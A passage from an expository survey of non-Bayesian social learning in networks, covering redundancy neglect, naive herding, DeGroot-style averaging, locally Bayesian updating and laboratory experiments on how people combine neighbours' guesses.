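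Most of this theory assumes that everyone follows the same rule and never changes it. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) shows that neither assumption is necessary when informative signals keep arriving. Its agents combine neighbours' beliefs in different ways, which can change over time, and then apply Bayes' rule to their own new signals. Everyone still becomes certain of the truth if the network is fixed and strongly connected and the rules meet certain conditions.

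Influence also works differently when agents keep receiving evidence. In Golub and Jackson's model, a hub's initial error stays in the consensus forever because nobody receives a second signal. With fresh signals, the error fades, and the pattern of influence mainly affects how fast agents learn. But Oukaci and colleagues find that a single uninformed agent can slow the whole network so much that its errors no longer shrink exponentially.

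### People who start with no opinion

The DeGroot model gives everyone a signal at the start, which is unrealistic for something like a new loan scheme that few people have heard of. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2021), in *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents*, give signals to only a few people, called seeds. Someone without an opinion says nothing. When she first hears one, she adopts it, or takes the average if she hears several at once. From then on she averages her own opinion with those of her informed neighbours.

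An early seed can therefore recruit many people before any averaging begins. In a line of 100 people where the 10th and the 31st are the seeds, the first 20 people hear from the first seed and the other 80 from the second. When the two groups meet and start averaging, the second seed's signal has about four times the weight of the first, although both seeds have two neighbours and equally good signals. The consensus then carries as much information as about 1.5 independent signals, instead of two. In general, a seed's influence is roughly the share of the network that first hears of the matter from that seed, counting people with more links more heavily.

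This breaks the link between equality and learning. Banerjee and colleagues construct a network in which nobody has more than three contacts, so averaging would work well if everyone had a signal. A branching tree in the middle connects to points spread around a circle. With ten billion people on the circle, these points are about 3,300 people apart, but news can cross the tree in 42 steps. If a few seeds are chosen at random, the opinion of the seed nearest to one of these points usually crosses the tree and reaches the rest of the circle before the other seeds' opinions have spread far. Banerjee and colleagues call this seed a "belief dictator".

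Such a network is contrived, and they prove that several more realistic kinds preserve most of the seeds' information. In their simulations on the networks of 75 Indian villages, an average of 22.4% of the information was lost, rising to 34.4% when the seeds were close together. Banerjee and colleagues (2019) illustrate why in the working-paper version with a circle, where only the people at the edges of each informed cluster have uninformed neighbours to recruit. With three distant clusters, the consensus depends on about six signals, however many informed people each cluster contains.

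Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan find that this extra loss disappears if people also communicate how confident they are. Someone who has just heard a rumour then passes it on as one signal's worth of evidence, and she doesn't resist the next rumour as if she had an opinion of her own. The long-run outcome depends on how good each seed's signal is and how central the seed is, and no longer on clustering. But the agents who communicate their confidence are the same ones who mistake three signals for 8,119, so their estimates are more trustworthy than their confidence.

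### Learning the weights from past cases

An agent who doesn't know the network could also learn from experience how to combine what she hears. In Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025), *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, each agent sees some features of many past cases, along with her predecessors' predictions and the correct answers. She fits a regression to predict the answer and passes her own predictions on. Information passes through the network once and never returns to its source.

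An agent can use regression to correct for redundancy without knowing the network. If agent 0 had a record of many earlier questions on which the same crowd had followed the same source, and knew the correct answers, she could learn from the data to give agent 1's report the negative weight that a Bayesian derives from the network.

Kearns and colleagues show a different weakness of this kind of learning. Suppose the answer *y* and a feature *x* are independent, one agent sees only *x*, and a second sees only *y* − *x*. Together, their observations determine *y* exactly. But *x* alone is useless for predicting *y*, so the first agent always predicts the same number, and the second learns nothing from her. If *x* and *y* each have a variance of 1, the second agent's mean squared error can't fall below one half.

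A hub that hears from everyone can therefore fail even when its neighbours' evidence would jointly give a perfect prediction, whereas the Bayesian hub with independent signals needed only one round. Long chains do better if agents who see each feature appear repeatedly along them, because later agents can then use evidence that looked worthless the first time. The required length grows quickly with the desired accuracy. Under Kearns and colleagues' guarantee for linear predictions, halving the remaining error takes a chain about four times as long.

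## Agents who ignore where their neighbours' opinions came from

An agent with no record of past cases has to judge for herself what the opinions around her are worth. If she doesn't average them, she may fall into redundancy neglect. Eyster and Rabin (2010) built the standard model of this error in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*. Their agents learn sequentially, and each assumes that every earlier action reflects only that person's private signal. This mistake is the sequential counterpart of persuasion bias. Eyster and Rabin attribute it to people's inattention, which keeps them from following the reasoning one step further back, rather than to a belief that everyone else is incapable of learning from others.

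### How the first signal multiplies

Suppose that everyone sees all earlier agents and reports an exact belief. Let $\ell_k$ be the log odds that agent *k*'s own signal supports, and $L_n$ the log odds that agent *n* reports. A Bayesian needs only the latest report, which already contains every earlier signal, so she reports $L_{n-1}+\ell_n$. A naive agent adds up all the reports she sees:

$$L_n=\ell_n+\sum_{j<n}L_j$$

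The first four reports are then

$$L_1=\ell_1,\qquad L_2=\ell_1+\ell_2,\qquad L_3=2\ell_1+\ell_2+\ell_3,\qquad L_4=4\ell_1+2\ell_2+\ell_3+\ell_4$$

The second agent makes no mistake, because the first had only her own signal. The fourth agent counts the second signal twice and the first signal four times. She gets the first signal once from agent 1, once from agent 2 and twice from agent 3, who had already double-counted it. In general, agent *n* counts an earlier signal *k* $2^{n-1-k}$ times, once for every chain of observation from her back to agent *k*. The tenth agent counts 512 signals in all, and 256 of them are copies of the first. The first signal has half of the total weight and the second a quarter, however long the line grows.

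Eyster and Rabin simulated this with the signals used earlier for the line, where an agent on her own is wrong 25% of the time. The second agent was at least 95% sure of the wrong state in 0.6% of cases. The figure was 2.2% for the third agent and 7.4% for the fifth, and it levelled off at 11.2% by the tenth. Among Bayesians, the figure never rose above 0.7% and fell to 0.2% by the tenth agent.

Naive agents are therefore right about 89% of the time, compared with 75% if they decided alone. They differ from Bayesians in how sure they are when they are wrong. In any network, and whatever she observes, a Bayesian with even prior odds will be 99% sure of a false state at most once in 99 times. Bayesians can still herd on a false state often, but only when they are less sure of it.

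Whether naive agents would be better off ignoring one another depends on how heavily overconfidence is penalised. If the loss is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, late agents lose about 0.11 on average, compared with 0.17 for people who report what their own signals suggest. If the loss is the fourth power of that gap, late agents still lose about 0.11, while someone who always answered "50%" would lose only 0.06. In another version of the model, three people take turns forever, and each gets a new signal every turn. Any of them would learn the true state by ignoring the other two, but when they learn from one another, they may become increasingly sure of the wrong state.

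Naive agents' beliefs always converge to certainty, whether right or wrong. The original proof showed that a certain running total is never exactly zero, but not that it stays away from zero in the limit. *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"* (Sánchez Peña, 2026) closed this gap. An odd corollary is that if a long run of agents all stay between 90% and 99% sure that the bag is blue, it is probably red. Naive beliefs normally grow more extreme, so only a steady supply of red signals could have kept them in that range.

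### When a Bayesian should move against an opinion

In *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, Eyster and Rabin (2013) ask what rational agents would do instead, and the answer is often strange. One of their examples is a tourist choosing a café. Suppose that a newspaper review puts the odds that the café is good at 5 to 1. Two locals read the review, try the café separately and now put the odds at 2 to 1 each. Their own visits must have been disappointing, since each visit multiplied the odds by 2/5. A tourist who knows all this should calculate

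$$5\times\frac25\times\frac25=0.8$$

which is a probability of 44%. All three sources think that the café is probably good, and she rightly concludes that it probably isn't. In log odds, she adds the two locals' opinions and subtracts the newspaper's. The better the review, for given opinions among the locals, the less she should think of the café. A naive tourist would multiply 5 by 2 by 2 and be 95% sure that it was good.

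Subtracting an opinion in this way is *anti-imitation*, which agent 0 also needed when she knew whom the crowd had heard. Eyster and Rabin show that when agents report exact beliefs and can recover every signal that matters, somebody has to anti-imitate if and only if the network contains the tourist's situation, in which two people have heard the same source, directly or through others, but not each other, and a fourth person sees all three. A single line in which everyone sees everyone before her is one of the few familiar arrangements without this pattern, but having people act three at a time is enough to create it.

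Even when everyone reports the same opinion, the evidence can favour the opposite conclusion. Suppose three people independently report a 60% probability that a claim is true, and three more see those reports and also report 60%. The first three reports together justify 77%, so each of the second three must have received a signal against the claim, strong enough to bring her estimate back down to 60%. A seventh person who works this through should put the probability at about 23%, while a naive one, who treats all six reports as independent, would put it at 92%.

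According to *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful* (2014), rational people do imitate, but they imitate at most one person on net in any interconnected group. Finding that diners or investors follow others therefore doesn't show whether they are being rational. A researcher has to find out whether they follow others more than a rational person would. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) think it unrealistic that anyone who sees all their neighbours choose the same restaurant, stock or drug would fully account for how much those choices repeat the same information.

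### Why mild neglect is enough

Few people would take a hundred diners for a hundred independent judgements. Eyster and Rabin therefore prove a theorem about much weaker neglect. Suppose that private signals can be arbitrarily strong, that agents always give their own signals some weight but not unlimited weight, and that nobody anti-imitates. Suppose also that, for some number *N* and some *c* above zero, whenever an agent's last *N* predecessors all raise their log odds by an amount *x*, she raises hers by at least

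$$(1+c)\,x$$

Agents who ignore where their neighbours' opinions came from can, with positive probability, all become certain of the wrong state. This can happen even if they treat the last ten people as only slightly more than one independent source. Each round of agents magnifies the opinions of the previous round, so the weight on early signals grows exponentially, while each new signal enters only once. Trusting their own signals far too much doesn't remove the risk, because a fixed amount of extra weight can't offset exponential growth.

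The theorem guarantees only a positive probability, which may be tiny. In one of the paper's examples, though, the probability is close to 1. Doctors choose among an endless supply of drugs, most of them useless. A good drug cures 20% of patients and a bad one 10%. Doctors see what earlier doctors prescribed but not whether the patients recovered. A rational doctor who has had one success with a drug gives it up after six failures. Her rational successors know that everyone after her was only imitating, so even after watching 32 doctors persist with the drug, they give it up if their own first six patients fail to recover. A naive doctor takes each of those 32 decisions as another cure and would continue through about 190 failures.

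If each doctor sees few patients, naive doctors will almost certainly stick forever with the first drug that appears to cure a patient. When one drug in ten is good, that first drug is bad 82% of the time. Eyster and Rabin's example is mercury, which was the leading treatment for syphilis for about four centuries. They concede that even now it is surprisingly hard to prove that mercury did more harm than good, so the case illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it.

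### Why denser networks do worse

Dasaratha and He (2020), in *Network structure and naive sequential learning*, calculate exactly how often naive agents go wrong and how this depends on the network. Private signals are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and mean +1 in one state and −1 in the other. Agents again report exact beliefs, but each now multiplies a predecessor's log odds by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding them to her own. A low weight can represent a weak tie. It can also mean that the agent underrates other people's evidence, since she gives their signals weight *q* if she thinks those signals have variance σ²/*q*.

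Suppose that every weight is *q*, and let $T_n$ be the sum of the first *n* reports. Then

$$L_n=\ell_n+q\,T_{n-1},\qquad T_n=(1+q)\,T_{n-1}+\ell_n$$

The sum grows by a factor of 1 + *q* with each agent, and so does the weight of every signal already in it. Working back to the start gives

$$L_n=\ell_n+q\sum_{k<n}(1+q)^{\,n-1-k}\,\ell_k$$

These weights add up to $(1+q)^{n-1}$. Dividing by that total gives the influence of the *k*-th signal on any later agent:

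$$\frac{q}{(1+q)^k}$$

Each signal's share of the weight does not depend on the agent's own position, so the first signal influences the millionth agent as much as it does the tenth. With *q* = 1, the first signal gets half the weight, the second a quarter, and so on, as in Eyster and Rabin's model.

In the long run, agents become certain of whichever state the weighted average of the signals favours. If the state is +1, that average has mean 1 and variance

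$$\sigma^2\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{q^2}{(1+q)^{2k}}=\sigma^2\,\frac{q}{q+2}$$

The probability that it falls below zero, and that everyone ends up certain of the wrong state, is therefore

$$\Phi\left(-\frac1\sigma\sqrt{\frac{q+2}{q}}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This matches Dasaratha and He's Proposition 5. The variance also shows that a crowd of any size is only as accurate as (*q* + 2)/*q* independent signals. With σ = 2, an agent on her own is wrong 31% of the time, and the formula gives these results:

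| Weight on each predecessor, *q* | Influence of the first signal | Independent signals that would do as well | Crowd ends up certain of the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 21 | 1.1% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 0.75 | 43% | 3.7 | 16.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 19.3% |

Bayesians who saw the same reports would learn the state at every one of these weights.

Denser links do harm because each new link opens many new routes, most of which lead back to the earliest agents. When weights are low, the early agents hardly influence one another, so their reports carry nearly independent evidence. But learning is slower in sparse networks. With σ = 2, the second, third and fourth agents do slightly better at *q* = 0.75 than at 0.25, while from the fifth onwards, agents do better at 0.25. At very low weights the crowd is almost sure to be right in the end, but early agents may wait a long time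 for any benefit, and at *q* = 0 nobody learns from anyone else. In Dasaratha and He's simulations, the same comparisons hold when *q* is the chance that a link exists, and they tested that version in a laboratory experiment with densities of 25% and 75%.

For any network in which all late agents are connected to some early one, they prove that naive agents learn the state if and only if each agent's influence on later agents shrinks to zero. The condition resembles Golub and Jackson's for averaging, but networks fail it far more easily. An averager's weights add up to 1, so a large group in which everyone weights everyone equally learns the truth. A naive agent's weights can add up to more than 1, and if the total exceeds 1 by some fixed margin for all but finitely many agents, learning fails. For example, suppose that an agent's weight on someone *d* places back is $\delta^d$. The agents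 learn only if $\delta$ is exactly one half. If it is higher, early signals dominate, and if it is lower, old evidence fades before enough new evidence arrives.

### Groups that disagree for ever

Dasaratha and He also divide the agents into two groups that alternate in the order of play. Each agent puts weight $q_s$ on members of its own group and $q_d$ on members of the other. If $q_d$ is above zero and agents report exact beliefs, the two groups end up agreeing. The long chains leading back to the early agents cross between the groups so often that both groups receive the same mixture of early signals.

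Raising either weight makes a wrong consensus more likely, and raising $q_d$ has a larger effect than raising $q_s$. Segregation therefore lowers the chance of a wrong consensus if the average weight stays the same, because opinions settle more slowly and more signals influence them before they do. The benefit is modest. With σ = 2, the chance of a wrong consensus is 13.2% when both weights are 0.5 and 12.2% when $q_s$ = 0.75 and $q_d$ = 0.25.

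With coarse communication, where people reveal only which state they think more likely, the outcome can be quite different. Suppose each person sees 60% of her own group's earlier guesses and 20% of the other group's. If the groups happen to start out on opposite sides, agent 101 sees about 30 people who agree with her group and 10 who don't. She treats each guess as an independent judgement that is right 69% of the time. After opposing guesses cancel out, the remaining 20 give odds of about 10 million to one in favour of her group's view. To go against it, she would need a private signal more than 15 standard deviations from its mean, and agent 201 would need a far stronger one.

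The chance of such a signal falls so fast along the line that its sum over all later agents is finite. So there is a positive probability that nobody ever disagrees with their own group, even though everyone sees more and more people from the other group who disagree with them. Bayesians in the same random network would eventually agree, by the theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues. The naive groups stay divided because agents ignore where opinions came from and because their guesses are coarse. Exact beliefs would let the more strongly convinced group persuade the other.

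### Bayesian about the part one can see

Many people know who their friends are and which of those friends know each other, but not the rest of the network. In *Learning in Local Networks*, a 2016 draft that Wei Li and Xu Tan later published as *Locally Bayesian learning in networks*, agents have this knowledge and behave as if the network contained only themselves and their neighbours. In every round, an agent predicts what each neighbour will report, given what she knows that neighbour has heard. If the report differs from her prediction, she attributes the difference to new evidence and adds that evidence to her own.

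On the line of A, B and C, such agents reach the correct Bayesian beliefs, because A can infer C's signal from B's report. More generally, they do so in any *social quilt*, a tree-like arrangement of groups in which all members of a group know each other. News enters each group once, and all the other members can see that they heard it at the same time.

The method fails when the network contains loops. Suppose that A, B, C and D stand in a circle and each knows only the two people beside them. A draws a blue ball and nobody else draws anything. A tells B and D, who both tell C. C doesn't know that B and D share another neighbour, so she concludes that there are two blue balls. B recognises one of these as the ball he told her about and takes the other for a second ball, and D does the same. A then hears from B and D and concludes that there are three balls, her own and one from each side,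 and C soon concludes that there are four. Everyone's confidence keeps rising without limit, even though only one ball was drawn. With several overlapping loops, the number of times the same draw is counted grows exponentially, and some agents' opinions may swing back and forth forever.

Two neighbours who know each other can also mislead an agent if they share a source she can't see. She takes their first reports for two separate pieces of news, so she expects each neighbour to react to the other's. They don't react, because they know it was the same news. She can explain this only by supposing that each has just received evidence against it, and her opinion then oscillates indefinitely.

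Locally Bayesian agents still make fewer mistakes than averagers, who count repeated information as new even when the repetition is among their own friends. The locally Bayesian method also works in any network if signals only rule out false states, because hearing twice that the bag is not green has the same effect as hearing it once.

Agents who follow the *Bayesian Peer Influence* heuristic of Levy and Razin (2018) make no such local corrections. They also learn repeatedly, and in every round they treat their neighbours' beliefs as independent evidence. Dasaratha and He (2017), in the working-paper version of their article, say that these agents make the same error as the agents in their own model but get results closer to those of the DeGroot rule, with large groups learning correctly under reasonable conditions on the network. The results differ because of timing. When everyone starts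 with a signal and all speak at once, the copies of each signal multiply at a similar rate, so double-counting inflates confidence without giving anyone's signal extra weight. When people act in sequence, the first to act gain extra influence that later people cannot offset.

Mueller-Frank and Neri call the same assumption *quasi-Bayesian updating* and apply it to people who know little about the network. They look for conditions on payoffs and signals under which such people learn correctly in every network. Whether neglect leads a society to false beliefs therefore depends on how individuals reason, who speaks when, and what they can express.

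### Knowing the network and failing to use it

In all these models, the agents make assumptions that a complete map of the network would contradict. *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) describes people for whom a map would not be enough, because they have the right diagram of what causes what but follow only some of its paths. *Belief propagation* is a method of Bayesian calculation that starts from such a diagram and passes each piece of evidence along the arrows, updating one unknown at a time.

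They derive redundancy neglect from agents' failure to make one inference. A predecessor's action depends on his own signal and on what he learned from others. Once an agent knows the action, finding out the signal should change her view of what he learned from others. If he was very optimistic and his own signal explains most of his optimism, what he learned from others can't have been very encouraging. Many people find this inference hard. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host then opens another door that hides no prize. His choice depends on both the contestant's pick and the location of the prize. Contestants who don't take both into account see no reason to switch doors, although switching would double their chance of winning.

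In Ellis and Spiegler's example, each player estimates the sum of all the signals so far. Player *t* sees her predecessor's estimate $a_{t-1}$, her own signal $s_t$ and also his signal $s_{t-1}$. His estimate already includes $s_{t-1}$, so she should report $a_{t-1}+s_t$. Instead she spreads his estimate evenly over the *t* signals behind it, keeps the shares of the *t* − 1 older ones, and adds the signal that she can see:

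$$s_t+s_{t-1}+\frac{t-1}{t}\,a_{t-1}$$

If everyone before her was Bayesian, the tenth player gives her predecessor's signal, $s_{t-1}$, a weight of 1.9 and each older signal a weight of 0.9. She counts $s_{t-1}$ nearly twice even though she knows that her predecessor saw it.

A more general result is that agents who draw no inferences from anything they haven't observed treat any two unobserved facts as independent, given what they have observed. This suggests that showing people the source's opinion might reduce neglect more than telling them that there was a common source. Ellis and Spiegler point to experiments on auctions, voting and markets in which people reason better after seeing another person's action than when they have to imagine it. But the framework leaves the modeller free to choose which paths an agent neglects. Also, an agent who follows more of the paths, but still not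 all of them, may make worse decisions than before.

### When neglect is a fair response

Taking opinions at face value is correct if one's neighbours really did guess alone, because their opinions are then independent. It is also harmless on a line where each agent sees only the person before her and hears his exact belief, because each signal then reaches her once. Eyster and Rabin note that their naive agents learn the truth in this case. When agents on the same line heard only a guess instead of an exact belief, the same assumption left them wrong 12.5% of the time. The theorem on confident error covers only societies in which everybody neglects redundancy, though Eyster and Rabin conjecture that neglect on average would be enough to produce the same result.

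Dasaratha and He point out that naive agents need to know only their own neighbourhoods, not the rest of the network or even the order in which others acted. The rule is therefore practical when the network is unknown, but it isn't necessarily right. Carol could have been 84% sure of blue, instead of 75%, only if she had been certain that Bob didn't copy Ann, and not knowing the network doesn't justify that certainty. Redundancy neglect is therefore a misspecified belief, meaning that it gives no probability to the true situation.

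People who don't know the network have good reason to discount agreement, but little reason to anti-imitate anyone in particular. The tourist can subtract the newspaper's opinion only because she knows that the locals read it. When agent 0 subtracted the wrong source's signal, she did worse than if she had listened to nobody.

Even a crude discount on others' reports can make agents much more accurate. Suppose that each agent sees all earlier reports, as in Eyster and Rabin's line, but adds the *average* of their log odds, rather than the sum, to her own. This requires no knowledge of the network. The first signal's influence then shrinks slowly towards zero, so by Dasaratha and He's condition the agents eventually learn the state. The thousandth agent is as accurate as someone with about 27 independent signals, whereas an agent who adds the reports is never more accurate than someone with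 three.

Averaging neighbours' opinions leaves an agent underconfident when those opinions are independent. If ten people each draw a ball and all say "blue", an onlooker who adds their log odds is rightly more than 99.9% sure, while one who averages them stays at the 70% that a single draw supports. To choose sensibly between the two rules, an onlooker needs at least a rough idea of how much the people around her copy one another.

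## Laboratory experiments in which people see the whole network

Several teams of experimenters have shown participants the whole network to test whether people correct for redundant information when they can. These participants can see who had the chance to copy whom, so if they still count the same signal twice, it isn't because they don't know the network.

### Three people are too few

Choi, Gale and Kariv began in 2005 with groups of three. Each participant could receive a signal that was right two times out of three, and then guessed the state round after round while watching one or both of the others. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) reviews this work and reports that a Bayesian model described the guesses well, provided that it let people make mistakes and allow for one another's mistakes.

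This is weak evidence against the DeGroot rule, because the two models hardly differ in such small groups. Chandrasekhar and colleagues calculated what Bayesian and DeGroot agents would do in the same three networks. In two of them, DeGroot agents who gave equal weight to everyone they saw would have made the same guesses as Bayesians. In the third, the guesses differed 15.5% of the time on average, largely because of ties.

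Corazzini and colleagues (2012) put four people in a network and asked them to estimate the average of everyone's signals as an exact number, which is more revealing than a guess. According to Chandrasekhar and colleagues, the final estimates showed the double-counting that repeated averaging produces.

### Overlap in plain sight

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, had participants estimate a number from several computer-generated reports instead of other people's estimates. In one version the reports were independent. In the other, most reports were averages of a fresh signal and one common signal, like the followers' estimates in Breza and colleagues' model. Participants knew this and also saw the common signal, so they could have recovered each fresh signal by doubling the average and subtracting the common signal.

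Most participants did not correctly allow for the overlap. On a scale where 0 is a correct allowance and 1 is no allowance, Enke and Zimmermann found a median of 0.68, compared with 0.05 when the reports were independent. Higher stakes, which nearly doubled average earnings, lowered the median only to 0.65, but it fell to zero in a simpler version of the task. Most participants could do the arithmetic but approached the problem in the wrong way. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* reports that drawing their attention to the overlap had large effects.

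The difficulty of the correction also mattered in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018). Each participant received a number as a signal, saw all earlier entries and estimated the sum of all the signals so far, including her own. When people moved one at a time, the right answer was the previous person's entry plus one's own signal, and 75% of participants gave it. The other 25% neglected redundancy, which made the estimates only mildly worse.

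Eyster and colleagues then had people move four at a time, which requires anti-imitation, meaning that people should subtract some of the earlier entries. Each entry in the second group contains all four signals from the first group. Someone in the third group should therefore add up the second group's entries, subtract each of the first group's entries three times, and add her own signal. If she simply adds up everything she sees, she counts the first group's signals five times. Few participants subtracted anything, and later estimates became far too extreme.

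### Seven people and a map

Chandrasekhar and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish Bayesians from people who follow the majority. The participants were 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka in 2011 and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City, in 2017. In groups of seven, they guessed which of two bags the experimenters had chosen. Each bag held seven balls, five of them in the bag's own colour, so a single draw matched the chosen bag's colour 71% of the time. Everyone had a map of the network showing their own position. In each round they saw their neighbours' guesses coloured in on the map and guessed again. They kept the sheets from earlier rounds, so the game did not test their memory. The game lasted six rounds on average, and a right answer could earn a villager most of a day's wage.

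Each DeGroot agent here adopts the majority guess from the last round, counting its own and its neighbours' guesses, and keeps its previous guess if there is a tie.

One of the three networks shows how this differs from Bayesian reasoning. It is a row of three triangles, with the middle one sharing a corner with each of the others. Suppose Eve is at one of the shared corners, and Fay and Gus are at the other two corners of her outer triangle. Fay and Gus know only each other and Eve, while Eve also knows the other two members of the middle triangle.

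If Fay and Gus both draw the wrong colour and the other five draw the right one, the majority rule leaves Fay and Gus wrong forever. In every round, Fay counts two wrong guesses, her own and Gus's, against Eve's right one. Gus does the same. Chandrasekhar and colleagues call such a group a *clan*. Formally, it has at least two members, and each of them has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. If a member has *a* links inside and *b* outside, and the whole clan agrees, the share of her neighbourhood that shares its opinion is at least

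$$\frac{a+1}{a+b+1}>\frac12\qquad\text{whenever } a\ge b$$

So outsiders cannot change her mind. The extra 1 in the numerator counts her own previous guess, so even an equal number of links is enough.

A Bayesian Fay would do better by repeating Eve's previous guess from the third round on, because Eve sees everyone whom Fay and Gus see, and others too. Eve should ignore Fay after the first round, because she can learn nothing new from Fay's later guesses. If four of the five first guesses that Eve sees, counting her own, are blue, she knows that most of the seven signals were blue and should guess blue from then on.

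Chandrasekhar and colleagues used these differences to identify four behaviours to look for. The table shows how often people departed from what Bayesians would do, with standard errors in percentage points. If everyone were a Bayesian and knew that everyone else was, all the rates would be zero.

| | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stays with a wrong guess that Bayesians would have given up | 94.6% (3.0) | 30.3% (14.4) |
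| Someone fails to copy a better-informed neighbour | 82.9% (3.8) | 54.5% (6.6) |
| Someone who could know the majority of signals changes her guess as the majority rule predicts | 94.5% (2.5) | 60.0% (11.7) |
| Someone responds to a neighbour who can't have learned anything new | 93.1% (2.0) | 61.4% (8.6) |

The villagers behaved almost exactly as majority followers would. The students were in between, though some of their figures are based on few cases. The first row, for example, has only 33 clans.

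People can be right not to copy a better-informed neighbour, as Fay would be if she suspected that Eve was only following the majority. The model allows for this doubt about other people's types, but not for doubt about the network. The last two rows are better evidence, because in the model a Bayesian would avoid those behaviours whatever she believed about other people. Both types report their signal in the first round and their local majority in the second, so Eve can interpret those guesses without knowing who is which type.

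Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, showed that the original rule for copying was too broad. A person should copy a neighbour only if that neighbour is better informed than she is and better informed than all her other neighbours. Otherwise, news may reach her through someone else while she is still repeating that neighbour's last guess. In this experiment, the correction affects one position, the free corner of the middle triangle, and the results don't change.

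### How many people were Bayesian

Chandrasekhar and colleagues also estimated the share of Bayesians that best explained all the guesses. It was 10% among the villagers, with a standard error of 13 percentage points, and 50% among the students, with a standard error of 18. When they analysed each person's decisions separately, they got 10% and 40%, with standard errors of 11 and 27.

The estimates are imprecise. The villagers' share could easily be zero, as it was in Chandrasekhar and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same Indian data. The 40-point gap between the two groups is about 1.8 times its standard error, slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The villagers and students differ much more clearly in how often their clans got stuck.

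Either model can also seem accurate, because the two usually predict the same guess. In that earlier analysis, the majority rule correctly described 88% of the villagers' guesses and the Bayesian model 82%. Only cases in which the predictions differ help show which model describes people better.

The Bayesian model may also have been too demanding. When the local majority was clear, about 13% of second-round guesses went against it in both countries, although both types of agent should have followed it. The model treats these as random slips that nobody expects. But if Eve knew that her neighbours slipped this often, she might sensibly reconsider what she had concluded from their second guesses. By the fourth round, in 58% of sessions, at least one person had seen guesses that were impossible under the model. Letting agents allow for slips would solve this, but Chandrasekhar and colleagues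 found the computation infeasible, because it would take about 377 million years if the simplest all-Bayesian calculation took one second.

### Clans in large networks

In theory, clans can permanently block learning. Suppose a network grows, but nobody ever has more than a fixed number of contacts. As before, almost everyone eventually guesses correctly if everyone is Bayesian and knows that the others are too. The same is true if everyone averages exact beliefs, because then even small changes of opinion spread into a clan. But if some people follow the majority of guesses, and small clans' share of the network doesn't shrink to zero as it grows, some people will stay wrong forever. Bayesians in the network can't prevent this, because once all the members of a clan of majority followers agree, they don't respond to anyone outside it.

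With the bags in this experiment, three majority followers who form a clan all start out wrong 2.3% of the time. They get stuck at least that often, because a clan can also come to agree on the wrong answer later. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated the majority rule on the information-sharing networks of 75 Indian villages, with signals that were right 60% of the time. On average, 20% to 25% of households got stuck on the wrong answer, and in the worst village more than 45% did.

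Close-knit groups have other uses, such as helping their members through bad harvests, so a village can't simply do without them. Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest village meetings, where people hear from others outside their circle.

### Eighteen people in seven networks

Agranov and colleagues used larger networks and also looked at cases in which Bayesians and majority followers should behave alike. Their participants, most of them students, played in groups of 18 and received signals that were right 70% of the time. Each group played ten games on the same network, and people changed places between games. A screen showed them the whole network and all of their neighbours' past guesses. A game normally ended once nobody had changed their guess for three rounds. The experiment included 410 games across seven networks.

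The table describes the networks and gives two results. The third column shows how often people switched in the second round if their first guess had put them in the minority among those they could see. The last column shows how often people copied a better-informed neighbour (in the strict sense of the 2024 comment) in the third round if they had disagreed with his second guess.

| Network | Shape | Switched to the local majority | Copied a better-informed neighbour |
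|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Everyone sees everyone | 62% | does not apply |
| Star | One centre, and 17 people who see only the centre | 48% | 46% |
| Connected spokes | One centre that links several small cliques | 54% | 36% |
| One gatekeeper | A clique of nine, one of whom is also the only contact of the other nine people | 35% | 43% outside the clique, 29% inside |
| Symmetric core–periphery | A clique of nine, each with one outside contact | 58% | 60% |
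| Two cores, one link | Two cliques of nine, joined by one link | 57% | 21% |
| Two cores, three links | Two cliques of nine, with one person in one linked to three in the other | 54% | 25% |

Bayesians who trusted one another to be Bayesian would score 100% in both columns, and majority followers would score 100% in the first.

People in the minority stuck with their guess more often than the evidence justified. Suppose that 12 people in the complete network guess "white" and six guess "blue". If everyone's first guess matched their signal, someone with a blue signal should put the odds on white at about 160 to 1. About 8% of first guesses went against the guesser's own signal, but allowing for that lowers the odds only to about 60 to 1. Yet 38% of people in the minority in this network stuck with their guess, while people in the majority kept theirs 98% of the time. Agranov and colleagues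 call this pattern *under-reaction*. It was weaker when the opposing majority was larger and when people had more neighbours.

*Under-imitation*, the failure to copy a better-informed neighbour, is easiest to judge in the star. By the second round, the person at the centre has seen all 18 signals, while everyone else has seen only two. Suppose someone at the edge has a blue signal and the centre has guessed "white" twice. At worst, the centre has reported only its own signal, and the two signals cancel out. If there is any chance that the centre has listened to the other 16 people, the evidence favours white. People at the edge should therefore always copy the centre, but they copied only 46% of the time when they disagreed with it.

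They did respond to signs that the centre was listening. People who were connected only to the centre and disagreed with it were about 11 percentage points more likely to copy it if it had changed its guess between the first and second rounds. Neither model predicts this difference, because in both, only the centre's second guess matters. Agranov and colleagues conclude that people had some reason to distrust well-connected neighbours, who often under-reacted, but distrusted them far more than the evidence justified.

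### How the networks performed

Most changes of mind happened within three rounds, and early mistakes tended to last. Even among people who could see everyone, fewer than 87% of final guesses were correct. They could have been right 70% of the time by following their own signals alone, so they achieved less than 60% of the possible improvement.

The complete network did best. Networks with a single centre did about as well when the signals were nearly evenly split but, unlike the others, did not improve when more people had correct signals. The people in the centre were no more accurate at the end of a game when the majority they could see was larger. Agranov and colleagues suspect that people make more effort when well-informed neighbours can see their mistakes, but they could not settle this with their data.

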